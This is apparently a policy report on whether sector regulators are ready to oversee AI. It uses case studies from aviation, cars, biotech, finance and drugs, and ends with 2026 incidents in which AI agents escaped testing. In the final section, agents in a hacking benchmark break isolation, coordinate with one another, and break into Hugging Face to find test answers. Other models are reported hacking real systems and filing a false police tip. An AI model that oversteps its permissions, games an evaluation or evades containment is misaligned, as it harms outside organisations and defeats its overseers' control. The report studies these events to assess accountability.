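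The larger bank regulators have since narrowed their guidance. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) quotes the new version as leaving out generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that it still covers other kinds of AI and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. So it applies to a traditional credit-scoring formula, but not to a frontier model that reads loan applications and recommends decisions.

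The exclusion is defensible, because applying methods designed for narrow tools to a frontier model could produce a lot of paperwork and false confidence. Banks also still have a general duty to operate safely. But the agencies removed generative AI from the guidance before they had other guidance to cover it. The consultancy Protiviti reports that they promised to ask the industry for information about AI models.

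Britain's principles apply to models regardless of technology, so a British bank can't treat a frontier model as exempt. But the principles date from 2023, and a bank that follows them still has to work out for itself how to test a general-purpose model.

### The response to Mythos

Ten days before the American agencies issued that guidance, their government warned banks about the kind of AI the guidance excludes. On 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's leaders to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Regulators said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*.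 The Bank of Canada also held an emergency session.

Within days, the British authorities put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a standing forum of regulators and financial firms. Finance ministers and central bankers were meanwhile gathering in Washington for meetings that most had expected to be about the Middle East. Mythos dominated the discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), and the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us".

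Few banks could use Anthropic's Mythos model to check their own defences because the company had not released it to the public. Some Wall Street banks were testing it internally by mid-April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, said banks of all sizes had asked the Fed's staff how to get access, according to the newsletter Briefs. In July, Bailey wrote in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that the most powerful models were still restricted to trusted partners.

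Bailey thought some restriction was sensible, because thieves could also use the model to find banks' weaknesses. But this made access depend on a private company and, during the restrictions of June 2026, on the US government. A British regulator that thought a bank urgently needed the model could ask for access, but had no power to require it.

On 22 April the British forum announced that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The authorities had begun to react only about two weeks earlier, and the forum includes the firms it was judging. By July, Bailey was much less reassuring. When MPs asked him whether the risks had grown since January, his answer was "an unambiguous yes", and he named frontier AI as one of two main reasons, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) on financial stability.

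His letter explains that AI could disrupt banks even if no criminal ever used it. By 22 May, Anthropic said Mythos had found 23,019 possible weaknesses in open-source software, which banks and their suppliers use widely. Somebody has to check these and fix the real ones. A bank that has to install fixes daily instead of in monthly batches has less time to test each one, and a faulty fix can stop payments just as an attack can. Many banks might also install the same faulty fix from a shared supplier.

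In May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling firms how to find and fix weaknesses, manage suppliers and recover from attacks, all under existing rules. The Bank also planned to give more weight in its cyber stress tests to attacks that disrupt several firms at once. This would meet part of the Treasury Committee's request for AI stress tests, although the committee mainly wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks.

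Bailey was also considering tougher measures. Banks might have to show that they could rebuild critical systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a backup facility that could provide a minimum service. If attackers locked a bank out of its main payment system, for instance, the backup might let customers make essential payments while engineers rebuilt the rest.

He noted that success in simulated attacks did not prove that the models could reliably break into well-defended targets. This was fair in early July, but it became less reassuring over the summer, when AI agents being tested broke into real companies' systems.

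The financial authorities reacted to Mythos quickly, partly because their existing relationships with banks let them bring the right people together within days and follow up through ordinary supervision. But they could not control the developer, so nearly everything they did was meant to make banks harder to damage. Banks also depend on electricity and telecoms, which other regulators oversee, so Bailey wanted a coordinated response across sectors.

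### How much regulators know about AI in finance

Most financial authorities outside Britain are probably less ready than the British ones. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) drew on surveys of 628 respondents from financial firms, AI vendors and regulators across 151 countries, according to FinTech Global's *FinTechs dominate customer-facing AI use cases*. Of the 130 participating regulators, 40% were still only exploring AI for their own work and 2% had reached the most advanced stage, according to FStech's *Regulators lag behind FSIs in AI adoption, report finds*. Among financial firms, 40% were already expanding their use of AI or transforming their business with it.

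These figures are self-reported, and a regulator can supervise AI competently without using much of it. More worryingly, only 24% of the authorities collected data on how the industry was adopting AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. An authority without such data would struggle to discover that half its banks relied on the same model.

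In the same survey, cyberattacks and operational failures concerned 59% of regulators but only 32% of AI vendors, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*. The vendors may understand their products better, or they may have less to lose when a bank's systems fail.

The Bank of England and the FCA jointly survey firms about their use of AI, but only every two years. The 2024 survey came out well before Mythos and before most of the AI agents that banks can now buy.

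## How did sector regulators handle earlier new technologies?

Sector regulators have handled some new technologies very well and others badly, and missing legal powers explain only some of the failures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX until it understood the plane's software. It approved the plane anyway, and two crashes killed 346 people. But before the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had taken away much of the power of the regulators who might have restrained the insurer AIG. Official inquiries into cases like these are good evidence of how regulators fail, but much weaker evidence of how often they do.

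### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the plane's two sensors that measured the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

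On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. Less than five months later, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off.

The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing. American law lets the agency have qualified employees of the manufacturer check designs on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first reserved the safety documents about MCAS for its own engineers to review, but later delegated that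 review too.

Even a diligent FAA engineer would have struggled to understand MCAS from the paperwork. Boeing designed the software for unusual high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, but did not update some of the certification documents. It also scattered the description of the system across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS.

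Some of the confusion was deliberate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed with the plan.

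In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and rated the situation "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the result.

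In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not find out about the more powerful version until after the first crash.

The FAA met the first two of the five conditions, because it had power over Boeing and could keep the plane out of service. It failed the third because Boeing withheld information, and the fourth because it had too few experienced engineers to notice what was missing.

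The fifth condition, which includes independence, is more disputed. The House investigators called the FAA a victim of regulatory capture and described cases in which its managers had overruled its own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on a different plane. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Democratic staff wrote it, but the international experts reached similar conclusions about staffing and missing information. The experts also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39% of respondents had perceived such pressure.

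The FAA had delegated so much that it could no longer tell which parts it needed to check itself. Delegation alone was probably not the mistake, since most aviation authorities delegate and the international experts thought it could be safe as long as the regulator stayed closely involved.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. It appointed independent specialists to evaluate the redesign of MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information of the kind Boeing had withheld. Even after these reforms, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight in January 2024, and accident investigators partly blamed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing's factories.

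### Unintended acceleration in Toyota cars

In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine's throttle. By the 2000s most new cars had replaced the cable with sensors and a computer, so a software fault could in theory make a car speed up by itself. Complaints to NHTSA, the American road safety agency, about Toyotas doing this rose from 113 in 2003 to 421 in 2004. In August 2009 a Lexus, one of Toyota's brands, sped out of control and crashed in California, killing a highway patrol officer and three members of his family.

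NHTSA had no chance to examine the electronics before Toyota sold the cars, because it sets performance standards, leaves the design to manufacturers and looks for defects once the cars are on the road. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Process Improvements Are Needed for Identifying and Addressing Vehicle Safety Defects* (2011) reports that NHTSA's defects office had 53 employees and received roughly 40,000 complaints a year, or about 750 per employee. The office also had no test facilities of its own. Software faults may leave no physical trace, so inspecting a wrecked car might not reveal them.

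NHTSA had a good explanation for the unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. Floor mats had trapped some accelerator pedals, other pedals had stuck, and some drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million cars to fix the mats and pedals, and paid $48.8 million in penalties over the timing of several recalls. But when members of Congress asked in February 2010 whether the electronics might also be to blame, NHTSA could not give a convincing answer, so it asked NASA for help.

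The U.S. car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, brought in NASA engineers to help investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating unintentionally. The engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code and helped test whether electromagnetic radiation could cause the problem, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). After ten months, the two agencies reported finding no electronic cause of the dangerous incidents.

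The engineers identified two ways it could happen in theory. One was a software failure that the backup processor did not detect, but they found no evidence of this in the code. The other was a pair of faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a real pedal press.

NASA used Toyota's warranty repair records to test the second idea, that pairs of sensor faults were causing crashes. A single fault is much more likely than an exact pair, and it normally logs an error code, which leads to a repair. If pairs of faults were causing crashes, the records should have contained a great many repairs for single faults. They did not, so NASA concluded that this explanation was implausible.

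Experts from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, then reviewed the case. In the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), they agreed that NHTSA had been right to close it. But they found it "troubling" that the agency had needed so much help, since electronic throttles were simple compared with what carmakers were developing next.

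*The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a 2012 National Research Council report, recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set up a standing panel of outside experts and review the skills its investigators needed. The report did not call for NHTSA to hire a large team of electronics engineers, because the committee thought it unrealistic to expect the agency to employ every kind of specialist.

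This case was partly a success, because NHTSA's conclusion still looks right. But NASA acknowledged that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software is free of faults, and in 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that the throttle code was defective.

NHTSA failed the second condition because it could act only after people had bought the cars, and it failed the fourth because its staff could not judge the software. It also partly failed the third. Toyota intentionally hid information about defects from NHTSA and later forfeited $1.2 billion for doing so, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. The auditors found no evidence of undue pressure on NHTSA's investigators, so a regulator can fall behind a technology without being captured by industry.

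NHTSA was slow to improve. The 2011 audit had criticised it for having no formal training programme for investigators. Another audit followed in 2015, after General Motors recalled cars whose faulty ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags. It found that staff size, training and weak data analysis were still hampering NHTSA (Automotive Fleet, *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations*, 2015). In 2016 auditors checked whether the agency had carried out the 2011 recommendations and found its training still inadequate (Safety Research & Strategies, 2016).

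The National Academies' experts pointed out that the FAA oversaw the testing of new designs far more closely than NHTSA did. This was true of the FAA's legal powers and procedures, but Boeing applied to certify the MAX the same year they published this comparison.

### Biotechnology and the Coordinated Framework

The closest precedent for the sectoral approach to AI is the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which the White House issued in 1986. Like AI, genetic engineering had uses in many industries, and the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were mostly adequate for it. Agencies would regulate products according to their use rather than the technique used to make them. The FDA was responsible for food and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for pesticides and some microbes, and the Department of Agriculture for plants that might be pests.

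Each agency could review a product only if it happened to fit one of the agency's legal categories. The Department of Agriculture relied on laws about plant pests. This worked for years because developers usually inserted new genes into plants using a bacterium that causes plant disease, so the department could treat the resulting plant as a possible pest.

Then some developers began using a "gene gun", which shoots tiny particles coated with DNA into plant cells. In 2011 the department decided it had no authority over a weedkiller-resistant Kentucky bluegrass that the lawn company Scotts had made this way. It had regulated an earlier weedkiller-resistant grass from Scotts because it contained DNA from plant pests. The earlier grass had spread well beyond its trial site in Oregon, so both grasses posed a real risk of escape.

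In 2016 the department also concluded that it did not need to regulate a mushroom that scientists had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. In 2003 the FDA declined to regulate a genetically engineered aquarium fish that glows, mainly because nobody would eat it. These products were probably harmless, and the FDA said it had no evidence that the fish posed any extra danger to the environment. But the bluegrass and the mushroom went unregulated because of how their developers had made them, which has little to do with how risky they were.

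Regulators also ran into trouble when they approved a product for one use but not another. In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink, a maize that produces its own insecticide, but only as animal feed because the agency could not rule out allergic reactions in people. Two years later, campaigners found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies had to recall hundreds of products. The approval had depended on farmers and grain merchants keeping StarLink separate from maize meant for people, and nobody had made sure that they did. Government scientists later tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that StarLink was the cause.

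The agencies' capacity was also limited. In 2005 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that officials sometimes did not know where companies were growing experimental crops. In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a study that the three agencies requested, the National Academies warned that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies within five to ten years. The Academies thought existing law was flexible enough for many of these products, but saw possible gaps between the agencies' jurisdictions and recommended more staff and scientific expertise. Some consumer products might come under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which generally cannot require approval before sale.

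The framework thus failed the first two conditions for products outside its categories, and risked failing the fourth for products inside them. Yet supporters of the sectoral approach can fairly point to 30 years of new products without serious harm. A separate National Academies review in 2016 found no good evidence that food from engineered crops was riskier than other food.

I would put less weight on that record than they do, because it may mostly show that the crops were not very dangerous.

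The framework has also been hard to fix. The Department of Agriculture waited until 2020 to replace its pest test with rules based more on a plant's traits. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the new rules, which brought the old test back.

### Derivatives and AIG

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Over-the-counter derivatives are private deals between two parties, so others can't see them on an exchange. One kind, the credit default swap, works much like insurance. The seller receives regular payments and compensates the buyer if a borrower fails to repay a debt. But unlike insurers, sellers did not have to hold reserves against their losses.

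In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for public comments on whether over-the-counter derivatives needed more regulation. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission publicly objected the same day. Congress temporarily blocked the CFTC and then, in 2000, put most of these contracts outside its authority. By June 2008 their face value had grown about sevenfold to more than $670 trillion, although this figure greatly exaggerates the amount of money at risk.

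AIG, one of the largest insurance groups in the world, sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies but not this subsidiary. New York's insurance department had decided in 2000 that a swap was not insurance if the buyer did not own the debt it covered. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a savings bank regulator that mainly understood home loans, supervised the group as a whole because AIG owned a small savings bank.

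*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission that Congress created, found that the Office of Thrift Supervision could have examined AIG's subsidiary properly but did not do so until it was too late. The office's former director told the commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its swaps.

Many of the swaps covered securities made from home loans. As those securities lost value, AIG had to give its customers more cash as collateral, until it ran out. The Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion in September 2008, and the government's total commitment reached about $182 billion.

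The CFTC did not meet the first two conditions because Congress had removed its power. The thrift office had the power but did not meet the third and fourth, because it did not gather the right information or have staff who understood it. It was also poorly placed to act independently, because it relied on fees from the firms it supervised, and some of them could switch to another regulator by changing their legal form.

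However, four of the commission's ten members dissented from its broader account of the crisis, so the role of deregulated derivatives is still contested. AIG also lost a great deal of money by lending out securities owned by its insurance companies, which state regulators did supervise. Better control of swaps might therefore have made the collapse smaller without preventing it.

### Thalidomide and the safety of flying

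In September 1960 the American company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. Under the law at the time, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey found the evidence of safety incomplete and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the clock each time.

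Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing Merrell's application to sell thalidomide in the United States for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to nerve damage. She had studied the effects of drugs on pregnant animals years earlier, and she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide would not harm a foetus. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her. In November doctors in Germany made public evidence that thalidomide caused severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application a few months later without the FDA ever having formally refused it.

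Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, including some whose mothers had taken samples that Merrell gave doctors in loosely controlled trials. Britain had no regulator with the power to keep the drug off the market, and hundreds of British babies were born with serious defects. The very different results in two rich countries are unusually good evidence for prior approval. They are also evidence that good staff matter, because a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60-day review period run out.

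Aviation is a success on a much larger scale. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, credited FAA certification with a major role in this kind of safety record in his letter introducing the review.

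Flying has become safer partly because of regulators, but also because of airlines, manufacturers and better engines. Aviation does have very good ways of learning from mistakes. Independent investigators look for the cause of each serious accident and publish what they find. Pilots can also report their own errors confidentially to a scheme that NASA has run since 1976, so airlines and regulators can fix many problems before anyone dies.

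Thalidomide and new aircraft had to stay off the market while regulators looked for answers. Toyota's electronics and AIG's swaps continued to be sold while regulators still lacked answers. Even a strong approval power can fail if the regulator doesn't use it to get answers, as Kelsey did when she held up thalidomide because evidence was missing. The FAA had that power over the MAX but approved a system it barely understood.

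| Case | Power over the right company | Power to act beforehand | Information | Staff who could judge it | Money and independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Yes | Yes | Boeing withheld some | Too few | Doubtful |
| Toyota | Yes | No | Toyota withheld some | Borrowed from NASA | Small team, but no sign of undue pressure |
| Biotechnology | Only for some products | Only for some products | Patchy | Under strain | Under strain |
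| AIG's swaps | Thrift office yes, CFTC no | Thrift office yes, CFTC no | Thrift office did not gather enough | No | Doubtful |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Enough to justify waiting | Yes | Yes |

### How far the comparison with AI goes

We can't use these cases to estimate how likely a sector regulator is to fail with AI, since most of them are well known because something went wrong. A fair estimate would need a list of all the new technologies that reached a regulator such as the FAA over 30 years, and how it handled each one. I don't know of any such list. Hindsight also makes the failures look more avoidable than they were, because investigators knew which piece of software to examine, while the FAA had to certify a whole aircraft.

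However, some failures have probably gone unnoticed. If the sensors on those two flights had worked, the FAA's poor understanding of MCAS might never have become known.

The cases also don't show that a dedicated AI regulator would do better. The FAA is close to being a dedicated regulator for one technology, and so was Japan's nuclear safety agency before the 2011 Fukushima accident. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed that disaster partly on collusion between the regulators and the power company. A new AI regulator would face the same shortage of experts as existing regulators and the same dependence on companies for information. It could therefore suffer just as easily from what von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* calls "information capture".

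Reform has often worked without a new agency. After thalidomide, Congress required drug companies to prove that their products were effective as well as safe, and the FDA enforced the new rules. After the financial crisis, Congress gave the CFTC power over most swaps, as its former chair Brooksley Born had wanted, though it abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision. NHTSA is the clearest counterexample, because auditors were still complaining about its training five years after they first raised the problem.

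Most of these reforms came after people had died or lost a great deal of money. In *New rules?*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman and Davies (2024) found that British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions also developed in response to harm. They argue that the government should give AI regulators powers in advance and adjust those powers as evidence comes in. This seems right for catastrophic risks, where the first serious failure could be much worse than a plane crash. But they caution that no other technology is a perfect analogy for AI.

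AI models change faster than cars do. NASA could reasonably spend ten months studying a throttle system that would stay on the road for many years, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had two newer models by June. A regulator that borrowed experts for ten months would often finish its report on a model that few people still used. It would need experts on call, with access to new models before release.

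Frontier models also lack the fixed purpose of an aircraft, a drug or a car, and in this respect they are even harder to regulate than engineered crops. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, as under the plant-pest test, a regulator's power to act can depend on a detail that has little to do with the danger. The Act may cover a chatbot on a social network but not the same chatbot in a separate app.

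The cases do support a narrower conclusion: even if regulators are right that their powers are adequate, that doesn't show they are ready to oversee AI. The FAA had about as much authority over Boeing as any regulator could want, and it still missed the most dangerous feature of the 737 MAX. To judge whether a regulator is ready, Parliament or Congress would need to ask what companies must disclose, who checks the disclosures, and whether the regulator has ever delayed a product that a powerful company wanted to sell.

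Regulators might also learn from aviation how to identify risks before a catastrophe, but aviation's methods depend on people reporting accidents and near misses. AI developers had several near misses in 2026, when their agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems.

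## Which authorities acted when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

State attorneys general, the FTC and members of Congress opened inquiries after AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026. None acted before the most serious break-in, and by early November none of the inquiries appeared to have led to a penalty, a criminal charge or a court ruling. No sector regulator played a prominent role, probably because the agents were not working in any sector when they escaped.

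These incidents were containment failures, in which an AI system being tested or used internally acts on outside systems it was not meant to reach. They are the most direct test so far of how existing authorities respond when a developer loses track of its own model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early summer, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards in its customers' versions because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

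According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for a dataset related to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use, also took part.

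OpenAI had at least three warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with other agents and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, another alert showed that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July.

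About 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face from 10 to 13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the attack itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July.

OpenAI still did not know it was responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the effects of the attack. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm, and the next day the company asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

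Shutting everything down took another eight days. OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work involving the research models by 23 July, and it halted the main model's training on 25 July. It then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

### The other containment failures

The incident was one of several. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice acted on real outside accounts and services during its own security tests. So even expert government testers had trouble containing the models. Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Google made a similar disclosure in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

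OpenAI kept finding more cases. By 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Its models had bypassed these organisations' security, disrupted their services or otherwise affected them. By then, reporters had also described unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

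In a less technical incident in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was treated as spam and that the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The police probably had no way to tell that the tip came from an AI company's test, and victims who cannot recognise an incident depend on the developer to detect and report it.

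### Who responded, and with what powers

| Authority | Date in 2026 | What it did | Power behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | July | Received Hugging Face's report | Criminal law on hacking |
| Chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee | 31 July | Wrote to OpenAI | Congressional oversight |
| 15 state attorneys general | 3 August | Told OpenAI to keep its records and asked it to stop such tests | Consumer protection and privacy law |
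| 29 members of the House | 10 August | Asked OpenAI 23 questions | None to compel an answer |
| Alabama's attorney general | 24 August | Announced a subpoena | State investigative powers |
| Senate disaster management subcommittee | Early September | Opened an inquiry | Congressional oversight |
| California's attorney general | September and 1 October | Opened an investigation, then served a subpoena | State investigative powers |
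| FTC | 14 and 26 October | Demanded documents, then testimony | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices |

The FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved, but it is not publicly clear what the bureau did next. A prosecution would be difficult because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

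In early letters, members of Congress asked for information. Ogles (2026), the Republican who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, also raised the concern that safeguards on AI models can hinder people defending their networks. The longer list of questions, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), covered how often OpenAI's models had exceeded their permissions in the past year, how many of those cases the company had reported to any government body, and whether it had told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about the software flaws its agents had discovered. It is unclear whether CISA took part in the response.

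Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry came later and was more hostile. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the company's conduct "reckless" and wanted internal communications by 1 October. Senator Richard Blumenthal also sent questions, some about restrictions on the outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

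The states acted faster than the FTC. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues sent OpenAI a letter asking it to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop its advanced hacking tests until it showed that it could run them safely. The letter was not a court order, but it was the closest any authority came to trying to prevent another break-in.

Alabama issued the first publicly known demand with legal force, a subpoena described in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The subpoena came 34 days after OpenAI admitted its role. Nguyen and colleagues list further inquiries in Montana and Florida.

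The FTC opened its investigation in the summer but did not confirm it until 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*.

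The FTC's next step raises a question about its independence. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency demanded testimony from executives at several companies but named only Anthropic, on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had already warned investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government. The FTC's chairman also co-chairs President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC may have good reasons for its choices, since Anthropic's models had also broken into real systems. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an investigator this close to the White House is treating the companies equally.

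In October the task force announced that every AI company must immediately report and fix such incidents. It is unclear what law, if any, makes this requirement binding. Shortly before, the leading developers had agreed with the White House to strengthen internal oversight and accept independent audits, but that agreement is explicitly nonbinding.

Britain's AI Security Institute could not investigate a developer. In October, the government proposed inspecting foreign AI companies, which suggests that ministers did not think they could investigate a developer either.

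### Consumer law and a model that was not on sale

Much of the American response relies on laws meant to protect customers from dishonest or unfair businesses, but the model that led the attack had no customers. MLex (2026) asked several lawyers whether consumer law could apply anyway, and they disagreed.

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology suggested a false advertising case, in which investigators would compare OpenAI's public statements about safety with its practices. For example, if the company had told the public that it stops a test whenever an agent escapes, they could check that promise against the 27 June decision to continue. The FTC's request for marketing materials would help with such a case.

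A false advertising case would punish OpenAI for what it said about its testing, even though the danger came from the testing itself. A developer that made no promises would face much less risk from such a case, and its lawyers might advise it to publish less about safety.

The alternative is to argue that the testing was unfair. Under federal law, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, called it a "stretch" to apply consumer law to an internal test that did not directly affect consumers. He thought a creative lawyer could make the argument, but "a wise judge would not accept it".

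Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more hopeful. State attorneys general usually have more freedom than private individuals under these laws and do not have to build a case around one injured customer. Alabama's law also bans any other "unconscionable" practice in trade or commerce. OpenAI could argue that testing an unreleased model is not trade, and Alabama could respond that a company tests models in order to sell them.

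The amount of harm is also in dispute. Hugging Face's policy manager, Ian Reynolds, said the agents had not read any datasets, models or other user records. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which agents obtained some private data and copied private test material from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Raul saw no obviously significant damage beyond the cost of investigating and repairing the systems. He and Dong thought states might turn to public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community as a whole, but Raul doubted that this incident would make a good test case.

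A law based on harm to consumers is weakest when a company has a near miss. The Hugging Face incident was an important warning because agents coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered, but it did limited damage, so the legal case is weak. The same behaviour inside a hospital's network would have given prosecutors and consumer lawyers a much stronger case, but only after patients had been harmed.

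California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the broadest view of existing law. He said developers have a legal duty to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". If a court agreed, it would matter much less that the model was not on sale. Bonta's office was still gathering evidence.

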